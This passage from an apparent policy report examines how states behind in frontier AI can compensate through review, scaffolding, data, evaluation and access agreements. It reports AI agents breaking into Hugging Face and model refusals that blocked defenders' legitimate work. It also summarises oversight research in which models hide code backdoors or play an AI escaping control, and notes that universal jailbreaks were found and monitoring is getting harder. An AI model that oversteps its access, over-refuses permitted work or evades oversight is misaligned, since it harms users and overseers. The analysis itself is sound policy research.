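| Users install patches a month sooner | 4,000 | 40% |
| Developers issue patches twice as fast | 6,000 | 60% |
| A better model finds twice as many flaws | 3,000 | 15% |

In this formula, a better model helps users only if it also speeds up repairs. The formula multiplies the time a lead provides by the rate at which people can use that time, so an increase in either makes the other more valuable. If installing patches takes all of that time, even a very fast patching team won't close any vulnerabilities before it runs out.

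The order of repairs also matters. If 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws are serious and developers fix them in random order, users are safe from about 300 of the serious ones when the buffer ends. If developers fix the serious ones first, users are safe from all 1,000 after three months.

All users in the example are alike, but many hospitals, water companies and ports have old equipment and few security staff. Most of the first Glasswing partners were large American firms. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. A state with no frontier developer could organise much of this work itself, but it would start late if its software makers were not among the chosen partners.

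Staged access also delays the benefits of a new model for everyone outside the chosen group, and outsiders cannot check the developer's claims about a model they cannot use. These drawbacks are easier to justify if the people inside the group are fixing flaws that affect everyone else.

### When limits on use exclude a country's own side

Limits on use can keep a leading model from the people it is supposed to help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators there turned to a Chinese open-weight model because American models had refused their requests. A developer has good reason to block requests about working attack code, since an attacker and a victim may ask the same questions. But the investigators had an equally good reason to want quick answers, and the Chinese model, though weaker, was more useful to them because it would do the work.

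In this case the refusals probably did little to stop attackers, who could download the same Chinese model. Refusals would protect more if the American models had a harmful capability that no open-weight model had. One solution is to check who is asking, as OpenAI already does by offering approved defenders a model with enhanced cyber abilities. Such a programme helps in an emergency only if the victim has joined beforehand or can get approval within hours.

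In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI could combine scattered personal data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either, but that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. After Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

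Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses of its model, and the government responded with a ban meant to end nearly all uses. If those two uses made up 1 percent of what the armed forces wanted from Claude, the ban would also put the other 99 percent out of reach. The loss was smaller for work that another American model could do about as well. It was probably larger in cybersecurity, where the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by May despite the attempted ban.

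The Pentagon's position is strongest in an emergency, when a commander may have no time to ask a company whether an unusual operation breaks its terms. But a use can be legal even when a model is still too unreliable for it, and the developer may be the first to know. Congress could settle the two exceptions by writing them into law or rejecting them. The same limits would then apply to every supplier, and the armed forces would not have to give up a leading model to escape one company's terms.

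## Whether oversight can make up for a weaker model

A state with weaker models can try to make up the difference with better people and procedures. The best-known evidence that this can work comes from chess. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, the former world champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 "freestyle" tournament on Playchess.com, open to any combination of people and computers. People with computers dominated even Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the tournament, although several grandmasters had entered with powerful machines.

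The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had ratings of 1685 and 1398. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents were 1,000 points stronger. Without a computer, a player who is 1,000 points behind can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

of the available points, or about one point every 300 games. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to examine positions very deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one.

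This was only one tournament, and the final lasted four games. Good direction made up for less knowledge of chess and slower hardware, but the amateurs were directing software that was already very strong. They ran four commercial programs, and Kasparov had only tied his matches against two programs of that kind in 2003.

### How people's contribution to chess shrank

As chess programs kept improving, people found less to add. The effect is clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he won the 32nd world championship and why winning has become so hard. A few years earlier, he could still beat opponents by finding moves that their programs missed. In one game, the programs favoured a line that won a pawn because they did not search far enough ahead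 to reach the drawn endgame it led to. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame instead.

Neural-network engines have since removed most of these chances. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, long before computers mattered, with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a computer-chess forum thread about the next final, Jouni (2023) counted 55 draws up to then. Another member said he would not be surprised if the only win came from a player miscopying the engine's move.

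Chess may end in a draw when both sides play very well, so the many draws do not prove that people add nothing. But if some of the few wins come from clerical errors, human involvement can also do harm. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, explains that when a machine is much stronger than a person, the person has few chances to improve its choice and many to make it worse. People can still help by setting goals and by choosing and configuring the programs.

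It is also hard to know where a machine is weak. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes simulated teams that paired a strong engine with a program imitating human players. An expert could identify only a small part of what each partner did better than the other.

Oversight therefore helps when the overseer has information or judgement that the model lacks and can tell good output from bad. Edwards met both conditions in the endgame he had analysed. An officer who reviews an AI system's convoy route and knows that a bridge on it collapsed this morning also meets them, even if the system is far better at planning routes.

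### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly. A reviewer catches and corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers. If a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct answers the reviewer overturns, then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

which gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The review adds six points, but a rival's model that is right 90 percent of the time does better with no review at all. To draw level, the reviewer would have to catch 70 percent of the errors:

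0.76 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90

The rival can hire a reviewer too. The table shows how much the original reviewer, who catches half of the errors, would help better models.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy after review | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | +6 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 |
| 99% | 94.55% | −4.45 |

As a model improves, its reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. If the model is right a fraction a of the time, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors but wrongly changes a fraction f of its correct answers, review raises accuracy only when c / f is greater than a / (1 − a). This reviewer's c / f is 10, so review stops helping once the model is right about 91 percent of the time. Human review of chess engines' moves seems to have stopped helping in a similar way as the engines improved.

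If both sides use this reviewer, the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4.5. Review helps the follower more than the leader in this example, but the follower catches up only if its reviewers are considerably better than the leader's. The example assumes that the two models' errors are equally easy to catch. If a better model's remaining errors are subtler, the leader gains even less from review.

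Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who approves more items without properly checking them as the workload grows. In the model, sending everything for review lets through more danger than sending a well-chosen subset. The paper assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it, but the assumption is plausible.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers from a model that is right 80 percent of the time. The reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors but also changes 5 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones, so the final accuracy is 82 percent. If the reviewer checks only the 40 answers the model is least confident in, which contain 16 of the 20 errors, and catches 60 percent of those errors while still changing 5 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 88.4 percent. To choose the right 40, someone must first have tested how well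 the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

AI reviewers do not tire, but they miss many faults. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested them on the work of AI research agents. The best reviewer had a detection accuracy of 54.5 percent for faults in how the agents used their tools and 47.5 percent for faults in their reports. Small open-weight models did poorly in most settings. These figures are not exactly catch rates, but they are closer to the 50 percent in the example than to the 70 percent a follower would need.

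### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

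In one study they included, the AI classified pictures of birds correctly 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews in the same study, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 55 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it. By the formula above, if people corrected a fifth of the AI's errors on hotel reviews, they must also have overturned about 13 percent of its correct answers.

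Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

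Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People got 55.5 percent right alone. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 16 percentage points with the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 24 with the stronger one, GPT-4o.

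| Model | Alone | With a person (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 79.5% |

People with the weaker model therefore did about as well as the stronger model alone. This is the closest these experiments come to directly testing whether people can make up for a weaker model. When both models had a human partner, the stronger one still led, but the gap shrank from 32 points to about 8. However, both models date from 2024, and the people were much better than the weaker one to begin with. A partner who knew less than the model might not have helped as much.

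Being able to converse with the AI seems to have mattered. Riedl and Weidmann also examined data on 1,621 people, some of whom received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone. A reviewer who can question a model may therefore catch more errors than one who can only accept or reject its answer.

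Skill at working with AI was also partly separate from skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it, though they did no better when working alone. This may help explain how two amateurs could beat grandmasters. A state could select and train reviewers for this skill. Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found somewhat better results when participants learned whether they had been right. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when people had this feedback and with losses when they did not. An intelligence agency that rarely finds out whether its assessments were correct would struggle to give its reviewers this feedback.

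### Gains from outside the model

A follower can also improve what surrounds a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these non-model gains. Inference gain comes from using more computing power per question. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from tools and scaffolding. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw, by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. Asset gain comes from resources the model's developer lacks, such as a government's classified data.

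One simple inference gain comes from asking a model the same yes-or-no question five times and taking the majority answer. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 80 percent of the time reaches 94 percent, which beats a model that is right 90 percent of the time and answers once. But if the stronger model also answers five times, it reaches 99 percent. Real gains are smaller, since a model often repeats its mistakes. Extra answers also use compute, and China has much less of it than the United States. A follower could use extra answers for its most important questions, but probably not for everything.

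Scaffolding costs less to build than a stronger model, and in forecasting, good scaffolding has improved performance by as much as about nine months of model progress. But Goemans and colleagues point out that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it, so the leader can use it too. They also think complex scaffolds may improve a strong model more than a weak one. If so, the leader's advantage would grow once both sides had the same scaffold.

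Private data can help make up for a weaker model, and the leader cannot copy data it has no access to. A small country with complete health records might build a better diagnostic system on an open-weight model than a foreign company could build on a frontier one. Goemans and colleagues cite research showing that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. Such gains come more from data, tools and chips than from oversight, though someone still has to check that the finished system works.

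### When the overseer is weaker than the system

The people and programs checking an AI system may be unable to recognise a good answer if the system is much more capable than they are. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models of different strengths play four games, each between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it.

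- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program, and the guard reads the code to find it.
- In Debate, two opponents argue for different answers to a question, and the guard judges who is right.
- In Mafia, a party game, five guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the guard tries to stop it.

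Engels and colleagues rated the models' general ability and their skill in each role on an Elo scale like the one in chess. On this scale, a guard rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins one time in eleven. But a 400-point lead in general ability does not always mean a 400-point lead in a particular game, because the rules may favour one side.

Researchers have proposed bridging a large capability gap with a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain fails if any step does. Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed against a system with 400 points more general ability than the first overseer.

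| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, oversight fails about nine times in ten.

A chain of checks helps only if the task favours the guard. Suppose the rules give the guard a 600-point advantage and the opponent is 400 points stronger. A single check succeeds 76 percent of the time, while a chain of two checks, each across a 200-point gap in strength, succeeds 83 percent of the time. If the rules favour neither side, a single check succeeds 9 percent of the time and the two-check chain only 6 percent. An overseer should therefore look for tasks in which checking is much easier than cheating. Formal proofs are one example, so in mathematics even a weak overseer can check a very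 strong system.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds research progress on oversight methods in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a frontier company using one in production.

Engels and colleagues found that models generally become better overseers as their general ability improves, which would give the leader an advantage in oversight too. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) also finds that bigger models are generally better at answering questions and judging answers. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds no consistent link between a model's general ability and its skill at judging safety.

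*The Oversight Gap* (2026) suggests that good instructions may matter more than a more capable model. In its easiest test, nine models had to detect a mismatch that a 20-line program could find every time. They averaged 60.9 percent, where guessing would have scored 50. The more capable models did not clearly do better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. When the researchers gave the models a procedure to follow, the average rose to 83.8 percent. A competitor that trails in AI can write a good procedure as easily as the leader can, so this may be one of the easiest ways to make up for a weaker model.

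Oversight may get harder for everyone as models improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute based on 25 expert interviews, examines how oversight could get worse as systems take on longer and more independent tasks. In December the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The leader faces this problem first, because it has no stronger model to check its newest one with. A follower has a less capable system to oversee and may be able to rent the leader's model to check it. If the leader has to keep its best model off some important tasks because nobody can check the results, a follower loses little on those tasks by lacking it. But a follower that is only months behind will soon face the same problem.

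### States without a frontier developer

A state can become good at judging models without building them. Britain's best-known AI company, Google DeepMind, is American-owned, but the UK AI Security Institute has "priority access to top models". According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The institute works with companies on their safeguards, but the figure does not show how much of the improvement it caused, and every system it tested was still vulnerable.

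States can share this work. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute agreed to exchange research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany announced that they would work together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. A small state could join such a network with a few specialists in areas such as its own language or power grid.

An evaluation body can find a fault in a foreign company's model, but it cannot make the company fix it. A ministry that rents the model can only stop using it, and may not be able to check it properly. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a user may have a good monitor but lack logs, records of the model's tool use, or control over which version is running. An access agreement should therefore cover all three as well as the service.

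The service can also stop without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 as proof that even allies can lose access within days. Suppose a ministry rents a model that is right 90 percent of the time and loses access to it for 19 days in a year. Without a backup, it gets correct answers to about 85.3 percent of its questions over the year, slightly fewer than it would from the 80 percent model and reviewer in the earlier example. If it keeps that model and reviewer ready as a backup, the share rises to 89.8 percent. The backup would matter much more if the cut-off came during a crisis.

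Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such states combine guaranteed access with open-weight backups, their own facilities for running models and regional pooling of resources. They see no realistic way for most states to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, partly because training costs grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year. But any organisation can limit what a model can reach on its own network. They regard the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of such containment, which a state can practise without owning a frontier model.

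Open-weight models give a state more control. It can run them on its own computers, keep all the logs and retrain a faulty model, and no foreign government can switch them off. However, the best ones are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on them carries more political risk than people usually assume. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their weights. A state would keep its last copy, but that copy would fall steadily further behind the frontier.

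Most states would also have to import the chips to run these models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a bargain modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Good governance would then help a state obtain compute. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and they would need the support of the countries that control the chip supply. For now, a Malaysian company needs an American licence for advanced chips, however well Malaysia regulates AI.
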